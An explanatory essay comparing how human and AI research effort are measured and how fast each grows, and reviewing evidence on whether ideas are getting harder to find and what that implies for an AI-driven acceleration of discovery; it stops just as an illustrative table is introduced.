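# Human and AI research effort: how each is measured, how fast each grows, and what that implies for the pace of discovery

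## The comparison and the argument built on it

Research effort is the amount of work that goes into finding new ideas. Until recently people did nearly all of it, and economists measured it by counting researchers. AI systems now do some of it too, from writing code and analysing data to proving theorems, and the amount they can do is growing much faster than the number of human researchers. Some of those who study this growth expect science and technology to speed up sharply. Others expect a small or slow effect. They point out that ideas are getting harder to find and that experiments take time no matter how fast anyone thinks, and they doubt that more papers mean more knowledge.

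MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems do grows more than 500 times faster. This comparison rests on estimates of about 4% a year for people and about 25-fold a year for AI. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. The ratio is this high partly because it measures growth over a full year, and fast growth compounds much more within a year than slow growth does. Human effort doubles about every 18 years and AI effort about every 11 weeks, so the gap is still very large when measured by doubling times, at a ratio of roughly 80.

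Fast growth adds little, though, while the quantity that is growing is tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, and they call it parity when AI systems contribute as much as all human researchers do. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems now contributed one ten-thousandth of what people contribute. If their contribution grew 25-fold a year, it would add a quarter of one per cent to total research effort in the first year and about 6% in the second. In the third year, AI would pass parity and the total would more than double.

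### From research effort to progress

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains why the number of researchers matters to everyone else. Any number of people can use an idea at once. Making a million workers more productive with computers requires a million computers, but the spreadsheet program they use only has to be written once. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person, and people increase that stock by looking for new ones.

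Economists call that stock the technology level and write it A. They cannot observe it directly, so they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery with the same bakers and ovens makes 2% more bread than last year, its TFP has risen by 2%. TFP is an imperfect stand-in because it can also rise without any new discovery, as when workers move from badly run firms to better ones.

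Research productivity is the growth rate of technology, or of some measured quantity such as crop yield, divided by research effort. If a million researchers once kept technology growing at 1% a year and it now takes two million, research productivity has halved. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports a steep fall in research productivity in every area it examined.

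The *idea production function* puts these quantities together. In words: technology improves faster when more people look for ideas, though usually not in proportion to their number, and it improves more slowly the further it has already come, because people tend to find the easier ideas first. In symbols, with S for research effort:

(growth rate of A) = alpha × S^lambda × A^(−beta)

Alpha is a constant that sets the scale. Most of the dispute concerns the two exponents.

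Lambda represents the duplication effect, which economists also call "stepping on toes". When many researchers work at the same time, some pursue the same result and some of their time goes into coordination. At a lambda of 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At 0.75, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse take from Bloom and colleagues, having 100 times as many researchers makes progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). The right value for AI is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent duplication to the profession taking in less able people as it grows. Copies of an AI system are all equally able, which would put lambda closer to 1, but they may well have the same ideas, which would lower it.

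Beta is the depletion effect, or "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse use a beta of 2.4 for the economy as a whole. At that value, if technology doubles while the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate drops to less than a fifth of what it was (2^2.4 is about 5.3). With lambda at 0.75, restoring the old rate would take about nine times as many researchers.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the work of Bloom and colleagues calls it odd to treat exponential growth, meaning a constant percentage gain each year, as the baseline. Computer chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add vastly more than the first did, and it is unsurprising that it takes more people. The strength of this objection depends on beta. When beta is between 0 and 1, percentage gains get harder but gains of a fixed size get easier. When beta is above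 1, both get harder. Jones puts beta at about 0.2 for chip density, so the objection has force there. He puts it at about 3 for the United States economy (assuming a lambda of 1), so even fixed-size improvements have become harder there.

The function also explains why anyone would compare growth rates at all. Technology can grow at a steady pace only if the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the loss from harder ideas, and that happens when

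(growth rate of A) = lambda × (growth rate of S) / beta

With effort growing at 4% a year, lambda at 0.75 and beta at 2.4, the steady rate of progress is 1.25% a year. This rate depends on the growth of the research workforce but not on its size. A sudden jump in the number of researchers would speed up progress only temporarily. If the number stopped growing, progress would continue but ever more slowly. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant population of researchers cannot sustain even exponential growth.

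### The argument in five premises

Stripped of its numbers, the case for a sharp acceleration runs as follows.

1. Human research effort grows slowly.
2. AI research effort grows far faster.
3. AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort.
4. AI research effort can substitute for human research effort.
5. Enough extra research effort outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

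Therefore scientific and technological progress will accelerate.

The least contested of these claims is that human research effort grows slowly. In Jones's account, the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because a country cannot put more than all its people into research. Better schooling does not remove this limit, because twenty years of education raise a researcher's productivity by a fixed amount, and each generation has to start again. Critics object that the comparison counts every gain from better computers towards AI research effort but none towards human effort, even though human researchers use better computers too. They have a point, but tools would have to multiply each person's output many times over every year to close the gap.

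The rapid growth of AI research effort depends on trends in computing power and in the efficiency of AI software. The worry is that these trends depend on each other, so that if software stopped improving, investors would also stop paying for more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that even if growth slowed a hundredfold, total research effort would still grow far faster after parity than it does now. Their arithmetic is correct, since a hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, but that would be a much milder acceleration than the one they have in mind.

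MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their evidence in early 2025 came largely from benchmarks, standard sets of test questions and tasks, on which AI systems were catching up with experts or had passed them. But success at short, well-defined tasks with quick feedback does not show that a system can do research, which requires choosing a question and may involve a long wait for the answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this gap and expect developers to close it because of the money at stake. If parity comes later than they expect, so does the acceleration, but the rest of their argument still holds.

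An error about how far AI can replace human researchers would weaken the argument more. The unit of AI research effort is the *remote* researcher, who can think, write and calculate but cannot do physical lab work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that the tasks that slowly improving people still do limit total output, even when fast-improving machines do most of the others. The argument borrows Jones's idea production function, so the two sides share much of their theory. They disagree about whether any essential task will stay with people, and for how long. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research itself: if AI systems become cheaper to run but no more capable, there will be more automated researchers who all lack the same abilities, and people will become the limiting factor. MacAskill and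 Moorhouse accept that experiments, physical labour and equipment will slow research, but they doubt this will be enough to prevent a century's worth of progress within a decade.

The remaining question is whether extra research effort can outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automated research may boost output far more than rising difficulty reduces it, which would make difficulty "perhaps only a minor friction". The paper also says it is unclear whether rising difficulty has already begun to slow AI research. The idea production function supports the optimistic view as long as AI effort keeps growing quickly. Once that growth stops, the function implies that progress slows again, however large the AI workforce has become.

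Both sides must also assume that lambda and beta stay constant. Economists estimated beta from a period in which the world's research effort rose about twentyfold, and they had no firm way to separate it from lambda. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply both numbers to increases of a millionfold and more. They note that lambda might fall as the AI workforce grows, because the workforce would first finish the work that can be done in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments that must be run in sequence. Nobody has data on increases that large, so a formula that fits a twentyfold increase may be badly wrong for them.

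### Effort, findings and progress

The premises are about effort and the conclusion is about progress, and the two are easily confused. Effort is the input, meaning the hours that researchers work or the thinking that AI systems do. Findings are the outputs, such as papers, proofs, measurements and predicted structures. Progress is what the findings change once people build on them, such as how much grain a field yields or how many patients survive. If ten laboratories publish the same measurement, they put in ten times the effort of one laboratory and produce ten papers, but they add very little progress beyond what the first paper brought. The idea production function relates effort directly to progress and leaves out findings, with lambda as a rough allowance for the waste in between.

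More research output does not always bring faster discovery. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports what Kapoor and Narayanan call a production-progress gap, in which the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century while measures of breakthrough and disruption have flattened. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) simulates an economy in which firms make discoveries by combining existing ideas and choose how far apart those ideas should be. Past a certain level of automation, the firms combine ideas that are closer together, and knowledge grows more slowly. This result depends on the functions used in the model, but it shows that more AI research is consistent with slower growth of knowledge.

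AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows why findings are a poor measure of AI research effort. Scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. That is fifteen years of work for all of the world's roughly ten million researchers, at 2,000 hours a year each. Measured by findings, AlphaFold did fifteen times as much research in that year as all of them combined, but biology did not advance by anything like that much. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the predictions do not explain why a protein folds as it does, and they expect AlphaFold's largest contributions to come later, as researchers learn how to use it.

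## Human research effort and whether ideas are getting harder to find

The AlphaFold comparison assumes the world has roughly ten million researchers. How fast that number grows depends on what economists count, and they commonly use four measures.

### Four measures of effort

Headcount is the number of people who do research. A count in full-time equivalents adjusts for working time, so two lecturers who each spend half the week on research count as one researcher. Research spending is the total that firms, universities and governments pay for people and equipment. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of skilled workers that the money could hire.

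A made-up laboratory shows how these measures differ. It employs ten full-time researchers at $100,000 a year each, the going wage for skilled workers, and spends another $500,000 on equipment. Its headcount and full-time equivalent are both 10. Its total spending of $1.5 million would hire 15 skilled workers, so it has 15 effective researchers. It then hires ten junior people who spend half their time on research, and pays each $40,000 for that half. Headcount doubles to 20, and full-time equivalents rise by half, to 15. Spending rises to $1.9 million and effective researchers to 19, an increase of only 27%, because the new hires work fewer hours and earn less per hour. If every wage and price then doubled, spending would double, but the laboratory would still have 19 effective researchers.

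It is hard to decide who counts as a researcher. Many counts come from surveys of firms, but Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, point out that these surveys have large gaps. Firms outside manufacturing report only 30% of research and development (R&D), and Walmart reports none. Ekerdt and Wu instead count American college graduates in scientific, engineering and related jobs who name research or development as their main activity. This group grew more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, or a little over 3% a year. They also find that the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in 18 rich countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, or 2.3% a year. The 18 countries do not include China, India or South Korea, so the world total probably grew faster.

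The number of effective researchers has grown faster still. Bloom and colleagues find that it rose 23-fold in the United States after the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, close to the 4% in the comparison between human and AI effort. Their series is generous because it starts from the national accounts category "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

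Whether human effort grows at 2% or 4% a year matters little next to a 25-fold yearly rise in AI effort. It matters more for judging whether ideas are getting harder to find, because overstating the growth in effort looks like a fall in research productivity.

### Testing for a decline

Many theories of economic growth assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology improving by a fixed percentage every year. If so, research productivity is constant, and permanently enlarging the research workforce permanently raises the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption.

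The number of researchers in the whole economy has soared while growth has not, which seems to contradict the assumption. In the late 1990s, several economists defended it by arguing that a larger economy makes more products, so its researchers are spread across more of them. If 100 researchers work on ten products, and later 500 work on fifty, each product still has ten researchers and can improve as fast as before. Growth then stays the same even with five times as many researchers. The only way to check this explanation is to look at single products.

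Evidence from single products has the opposite weakness. Ideas for improving any one product might run out while inventors keep developing new technologies, as they did in moving from steam to electricity and then to semiconductors. Bloom and colleagues therefore needed both kinds of evidence, and looked for fields in which they could measure research output as well as effort. They divided the growth of each output by the effective number of researchers working on it.

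Dividing research spending by wages matters because wages, including researchers' wages, rise faster than prices. If spending were corrected only for inflation, research effort would seem to grow even if the number of researchers stayed the same. Research productivity would then seem to fall even if a constant number of researchers could sustain constant growth.

The table gives the results from the 2017 working paper. The crop figures cover only seed research, and the disease figures use clinical trials as the measure of effort. The half-life is the time research productivity takes to halve, calculated from its annual rate of decline.

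| Field and period | Growth of effort per year | Total fall in research productivity | Fall per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 4.3% | 41-fold | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 18-fold | 6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yield, 1969–2009 | 7.8% | 52-fold | 9.9% | 7 years |
| Soybean yield, 1969–2009 | 7.9% | 19-fold | 7.3% | 9 years |
| Cotton yield, 1969–2009 | 5.9% | 4-fold | 3.4% | 20 years |
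| Wheat yield, 1969–2009 | 4.5% | 12-fold | 6.1% | 11 years |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 6.0% | 5-fold | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 8.5% | 5-fold | 5.1% | 14 years |
| Breast cancer deaths, 1975–2006 | 9.0% | 23-fold | 10.1% | 7 years |
| Heart disease deaths, 1968–2011 | 7.1% | 25-fold | 7.2% | 10 years |

In the economy as a whole, nearly all of the decline in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. TFP growth fell by less than half between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research productivity did rise slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered.

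The best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35% a year, stayed steady for more than four decades. To measure the effort behind it, Bloom and colleagues collected data on the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers. They found that the same doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

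The size of the decline depends on what counts as chip research. In 1970, three quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each firm's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the 18-fold fall shrank to 8-fold. Using Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, mostly because Intel started so small, with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. The main risk in the whole calculation is that the early figures leave out firms that have since disappeared, which would make effort seem to rise faster than it did. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild for this reason, and even their lowest estimate is a large decline.

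The evidence from crops is slightly less uniform. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year, while research effort on better seeds grew between 6-fold and 23-fold. But herbicides and pesticides also raise yields. When Bloom and colleagues included research on crop protection, the fall in research productivity for corn shrank from 52-fold to 12-fold, and research productivity for cotton rose by 1.3% a year. The abstract of their published article says that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but for cotton this holds only when crop protection research is left out.

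Medicine is the hardest case to measure. Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved each year. That number showed little trend while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat. Because this count gives a minor drug the same weight as a cure, they also estimated the years of life saved by the falling death rate from a disease, and divided that by the number of publications on the disease. In the mid-1980s, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one.

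These medical results are the weakest of the set. Publications are a rough measure of effort, since researchers can split the same work into more papers. When Bloom and colleagues counted all publications on cancer instead of only those on trials, research productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 over 31 years. The result also depends on the starting date, because the productivity of cancer research rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. The decline for heart disease and breast cancer is large on either measure.

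Bloom and colleagues also examined firms listed on the stock market, in case the fields they had picked were unusual. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of these firms, by around 10% a year on average, halving about every seven years. They consider these data poorer than those in the case studies, and the firms differed widely. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the study alongside other research on the same question, and its title, including the "mostly", fits the cases above.

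### From the decline to beta

A falling research productivity does not yet say how strong the depletion effect is. For that one has to go back to the idea production function and ask what value of beta would produce the decline. Taking growth rates on both sides gives

(change in the growth rate of A, in % per year) = lambda × (growth rate of S) − beta × (growth rate of A)

In the United States, research effort grew 4.3% a year while research productivity fell 5.1% a year, so the growth rate of TFP must itself have shrunk by the difference, about 0.8% a year. With lambda at 1, beta is 5.1% divided by the average growth rate of TFP. Ekerdt and Wu report that the aggregate figures of Bloom and colleagues imply a beta of 3.1, which corresponds to TFP growth of about 1.65% a year.

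If lambda is 0.75, only three quarters of the growth in effort counts, or 3.2% a year. The depletion effect then has less growth to cancel out, and beta is (3.2 + 0.8) / 1.65, or about 2.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this value. The beta estimates of 3.1 and 2.4 come from the same data but assume different lambdas, so each is valid only with its own lambda.

The two pairs of values give almost the same result when research effort grows steadily. If effort grows at 4% a year, long-run progress is 1.29% a year with the first pair and 1.25% with the second. But a sudden burst of effort would speed up progress much more with a lambda of 1. Historical data are little help in choosing between the pairs, because research effort has never jumped like that.

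Bloom and colleagues used a lambda of 1 throughout and tried 0.75, which they had not estimated, only to check whether their results would hold. They preferred 1 for three reasons. Wages already give less weight to less able researchers. Duplication probably matters more when a field doubles in a year than when it doubles over decades. Economists also disagree on the right value, and some think it could exceed 1 if researchers help each other enough. Bloom and colleagues add that halving the growth rate of effort, an extreme correction, would still leave a decline in research productivity.

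Other estimates of beta vary widely. Economists usually report the exponent phi, which is 1 minus beta. Converted to beta, the values that Ekerdt and Wu list from earlier studies include 2.6 from Fernald and Jones, and 3, 5 and 20, the three values Jones considered in a 2002 article. Peters found a beta of only 0.12 in a study of how Germany's regions grew after the Second World War as people expelled from further east arrived. At that value, doubling technology would raise the number of researchers needed for the same rate of progress by less than a tenth.

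### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

Equitable Growth objected to the study, arguing that constant percentage growth is an odd thing to expect. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this. They define an idea as something that raises productivity by a certain percentage, and they write that in some ways a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

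The concession weakens their case less than it might seem. In medicine they counted new drugs per year and years of life saved instead of percentages, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade, and they still found declines. Corn yields have roughly doubled since 1960, so a 1% increase is now about twice as many bushels as it was then. Counting in bushels would therefore turn the 52-fold decline for corn seeds into one of about 26-fold. For the American economy, a beta of 3.1 implies that TFP a little more than tripled over the period, so counting in steps of fixed size would reduce the 41-fold decline to roughly 12-fold.

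Chips remain the exception because their density grew so much. Transistor counts are the better measure for someone who wants a computer with enough memory for a given task, but judging whether living standards can keep rising by 2% a year requires percentage growth rates.

### Less able researchers, or harder ideas?

Few critics dispute that research effort has risen faster than growth. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research are falling but disputes that the cause is ideas getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu offer the most developed alternative explanation, arguing that a good part of the decline comes from the researchers themselves.

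Between 1960 and 2017, the share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%, and the share working as researchers rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the ablest people went into research first, this expansion must have drawn in people of lower average ability. Ekerdt and Wu used earnings to test whether it did. Researchers who left for other work had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned nearly 20% more than the colleagues they left. So people who move into or out of research are weaker than the typical researcher but stronger than the typical graduate in other work.

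The spread of earnings among graduates also widened as colleges expanded, as one would expect if the newcomers were less able. From these facts Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall comes from the growth of college education. A smaller share of graduates now go into research, which raised average ability slightly.

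The estimate depends heavily on the model. In the model, the underlying spread of talent is fixed, so a wider spread of pay implies weaker entrants, but pay can also spread out because employers have come to reward the same differences in talent more. Other evidence does suggest that entrants have become weaker. In an appendix of July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare American scientists and engineers from two generations, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. The later group has lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test, while the scores of other workers show no such shift. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, whom Ekerdt and Wu cite, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes in 2002.

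Ekerdt and Wu show that Bloom and colleagues' method does not solve this problem. Bloom and colleagues had thought it did, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. Suppose a country doubles its researchers by hiring people half as able and paying them half as much. Spending rises by 50%, which is the correct increase in effort. But the method then divides spending by the average graduate's pay. If that pay has fallen by a quarter because the average graduate is also less able, dividing 1.5 by 0.75 gives 2, the same increase as in headcount. Bloom and colleagues saw this risk, and found similar results when they repeated their calculations with national income per person in place of graduate pay.

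A fall in researchers' average ability would explain part of the decline in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers became half as able, a fourfold fall remains. According to the latest summary of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, which uses data up to 2021, average ability has halved, so the true decline is half of what earlier work documented. In Ekerdt and Wu's view, both ideas and good researchers are getting harder to find.

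Even so, correcting for ability greatly lowers beta. Using a plain headcount, Ekerdt and Wu get a beta of 1.8 for the United States. The correction raises the predicted long-run growth rate by a factor of 1.85. That rate is inversely proportional to beta, so beta drops to roughly 1. Below 1, improvements of a fixed size get easier with time. With beta at 1 and no duplication, technology that is twice as advanced needs only twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate. The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply about nine times as many.

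Ekerdt and Wu treat duplication and falling researcher ability as separate effects. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, while average ability falls as their share of the workforce rises. If population and the number of researchers grew at the same pace, average ability would stop falling but duplication would continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse are therefore not quite right to present this work as showing that falling ability accounts for about half of the duplication effect.

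The distinction matters for AI systems because copies are all equally able, so adding more of them would not lower average ability. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, ideas have also become harder to find by less than the historical record suggests, which would help AI systems too. But their result gives no reason to think that copies would duplicate each other's work any less than people do.

### More patents and less growth

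A more direct challenge came from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which used confidential business records to follow the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Bloom and colleagues had compared research effort directly with growth. Fort and colleagues separately measured how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth goes with those patents.

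*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D has risen, and that a given percentage increase in R&D brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. The 2025 version also reported little evidence that firms in general had become worse at producing high-quality patents.

The second half also held up, in one sense. Firms whose patents grow faster still have faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that patents do not explain has fallen. To use invented percentages, if firms without new patents once grew by 2% a year and a certain rate of patenting added another 1%, the findings of Fort and colleagues imply that the same rate of patenting still adds 1%, but firms without new patents now grow by less than 2%. They conclude that innovation by firms contributes as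 much to growth as it did four decades ago.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) also argues that ideas are not getting harder to find, as does Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which is written for general readers.

Fort and colleagues' argument depends heavily on whether patents are a good measure of ideas. Firms can split one invention among several patents, or file patents mainly to keep rivals away, and either practice would raise patents per dollar without producing more ideas. Fort and colleagues can answer that this would have weakened the link between patents and growth, which did not weaken. But that link is a correlation across firms, and a company that is growing for other reasons may also have more money to spend on patents.

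Evidence on individual inventors is less encouraging. In their 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu counted how often later patents cited inventors' work from the first ten years of their careers. Inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, adjusted for patent year, and produced fewer breakthroughs. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this need not mean lower ability, since people may also need longer to learn what others have already found. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with the view that no part of inventing has become harder. Both findings could be true if firms get more patents for their money while each inventor produces less work that others build on.

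The growth that patents do not explain could also have several sources, including the spread of good management, the movement of workers to better firms and the use of ideas from outside the firm, such as from a university or a foreign competitor. If the flow of useful ideas from basic science had slowed, the effect might appear in this part of growth, and ideas would be getting harder to find, though not inside the firms that Fort and colleagues studied. Their work makes it much less likely that corporate inventors are running out of things to patent, but it does not explain why the other sources of productivity growth now contribute less than they used to.

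### What the decline means for automated research

If depletion is the main cause of the decline, steady progress needs ever more effort, which people cannot supply forever. If human effort stopped growing while technology was improving at 1.25% a year, the rate of progress would halve in about 33 years with a beta of 2.4, or about 26 years with a beta of 3.1. A new source of research effort that keeps growing is therefore worth more if ideas are getting harder to find than if a fixed workforce could keep progress going.

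Rapid growth in AI research effort would use up ideas faster. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so steeply in semiconductors because effort there rose so steeply. The chip industry took 43 years to raise its research effort 18-fold. AI research effort growing 25-fold a year would rise that much in eleven months. So if AI systems came to do most research, research productivity would probably fall more sharply than it ever has, but progress could still speed up. With a lambda of 0.75, for example, a 25-fold rise in total effort would at first make progress about 11 times as fast, while research productivity dropped by more than half. Each further gain would take more researchers than the last, and whether that matters depends on how much the researchers cost.

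*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, explains how the conclusions change if Fort and colleagues are right. If growth has slowed because each researcher achieves less, the remedy is more researchers, and perhaps better ones, and AI systems could provide both. But if firms find ideas as readily as before and growth has slowed for other reasons, adding researchers does not address those reasons. AI systems could then produce many inventions, and each might still be worth as much as a patent was in the 1980s, while the other sources of growth kept shrinking.

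## How AI research effort is counted

Surveys can count human researchers but not AI researchers, because an AI system may go from thousands of running copies to none within a day, and each copy may switch from studying a protein to planning a holiday within a minute. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore measure AI research effort by its contribution, expressed as an equivalent number of remote human researchers. They define parity as the point where the AI contribution is worth as much as doubling the number of human researchers would be in a world without advanced AI.

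Under this definition, an AI system need not work alone to count. If every scientist had an AI assistant that doubled her output, that would be parity, even if no AI system could finish a project by itself and all AI research stopped when the scientists stopped working. Elsewhere MacAskill and Moorhouse describe parity as the point at which AI systems can do almost all the research-relevant thinking that people do, which is a much higher bar. The argument for a sharp acceleration depends on the higher bar, because extra assistants that need a human partner add little once every scientist has enough of them.

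### Rebuilding the 25-fold figure

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth by how many more copies of an equally capable system could run each year. This depends on how much computing power each copy needs and how much inference compute (computing power for running trained systems) is available.

MacAskill and Moorhouse infer the first quantity from prices. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025, a customer could run Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for about $0.04 per million tokens, and it scored higher than GPT-3.5 on a wide-ranging knowledge test called MMLU (73% against 65%). The price had fallen 500-fold in less than three years. That works out to about eightfold a year if the fall is spread over three years, or 16-fold a year over two and a quarter years, and MacAskill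 and Moorhouse use a figure of tenfold a year.

The estimate for inference compute starts from Nvidia's AI chips, whose total computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The revenue of the major AI companies provides a check. It was growing two- to threefold a year, and each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, so a doubling of revenue would mean 2.7-fold growth in computing. The estimate uses 2.5-fold growth. Combined with a tenfold yearly increase in copies per chip, this gives 25-fold yearly growth in the number of copies.

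MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a theoretical reason for the tenfold gain. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computation in the largest training runs as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold. Effective training compute, which combines the two, therefore grows more than tenfold a year. Developers can use that growth to make a smaller model that matches last year's larger one and costs less to run. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that doubling effective training compute halves the running cost.

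One of the paper's footnotes suggests that training gains reduce the computation needed to run a model by less than the main text assumes. Developers get the most from a training run when they increase model size and training data together. A model half the size needs half as much computation to run, but it would normally also train on half as much data, so its training run would need only a quarter of the computation. Training therefore has to become four times as efficient, not twice, for the smaller model to match the larger one. At that rate, a tenfold gain in effective training compute cuts the computation needed to run a model by a factor of only about 3.2, and the number of copies grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. The same footnote cites an experiment with a simple board game in which ten times as much training cut running computation by a factor of about 15, which supports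 the main text's assumption. Theory alone does not settle which rate is right, so the tenfold figure depends mostly on the evidence from prices.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that 25-fold is probably too low, partly because it leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length before it answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, informally estimated that these improvements were worth another threefold gain a year, which would bring the total to 75-fold. The extra factor of three is open to doubt because many of these methods let the model compute for longer, which makes each copy more expensive to run. The 75-fold figure may also count some gains twice, because the fall in prices is measured by comparing finished models, which already benefit from these improvements.

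### Assumptions and scenarios

The 25-fold figure assumes that developers use every gain to run more copies of the same AI researcher and none to build a better one. It also assumes that research keeps a constant share of all inference compute and that twice as many copies do twice as much research. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the last assumption reasonable but open to disagreement.

The share of computing that goes to research could rise or fall. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. If that continues, Epoch AI expects a shortage that makes access to the best systems more expensive, and researchers would then have to outbid paying customers. But Epoch AI also finds that the leading AI companies do not use much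 of the world's AI computing power, so a lot more could still move into research. If research went from 1% of inference compute to 50%, AI research effort would rise 50-fold, but the share could then at most double again.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also work out what would happen if current trends change. In the table, the moderate and rapid scenarios cover the decade from 2025, while the conservative and aggressive scenarios cover the decade after parity, whenever that comes. The growth rates are yearly averages, and each figure for AI research effort is roughly the product of the three to its left.

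| Scenario | Training compute | Training algorithms | Inference compute | AI research effort | Total over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rates | 4.5× | 3× | 2.5× | at least 25× | – |
| Moderate | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× | at least 12× | at least 10^11 |
| Rapid | 2.5× | 8× | 2.5× | at least 50× | at least 10^17 |
| Conservative | none | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 10^7 |
| Aggressive | 2× | 5× | 2.5× | 25× | 10^14 |

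In the moderate scenario, training runs grow another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as the electricity supply, and algorithms improve more slowly than now. The rapid and aggressive scenarios add a software feedback loop, in which AI systems help improve AI software faster. In the conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing by the time of parity.

All four scenarios use the favourable exchange rate between training and running costs. With the rate from the footnote, AI research effort would grow about 5.6-fold a year in the moderate scenario, 11-fold in the rapid, threefold in the conservative and eightfold in the aggressive. Over ten years, using that rate would reduce the conservative total from ten million to a hundred thousand.

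### What "600 times faster" means

The ratio of 600 that MacAskill and Moorhouse report compares gains over one year, and the same growth rates would give a different ratio over any other period. Over one month, 25-fold yearly growth adds 31% and 4% yearly growth adds 0.33%, a ratio of 94. Over two years, the gains are 62,400% and 8.2%, a ratio of about 7,600.

Continuously compounded rates avoid this problem. The rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. AI effort grows 25-fold a year, so its rate is ln 25, or 3.22. Human effort grows by a factor of 1.04, so its rate is ln 1.04, or 0.039. The ratio of the two rates is about 82, the same as the ratio of the doubling times, which are 17.7 years for human effort and 79 days for AI effort.

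The choice of measure also affects the claim that total research effort would still speed up if AI progress slowed a hundredfold. The claim holds if the yearly percentage gain falls to a hundredth of its current value. But if each doubling took 100 times as long, AI effort would double every 21.5 years, or grow by 3.3% a year, which is slower than human effort grows now.

Simple percentages also exaggerate the differences between the scenarios. In the paper, AI effort grows 100 times as fast as human effort in the conservative scenario and at least 1,000 times as fast in the rapid one. When the same growth is measured with continuous compounding, the ratios are 41 and 100.

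### How the total behaves near parity

The table shows an invented case in which people contribute 100 units of research effort in year 0 and AI systems contribute 1. Each year, human effort grows by 4% and AI effort grows either fivefold or 25-fold.

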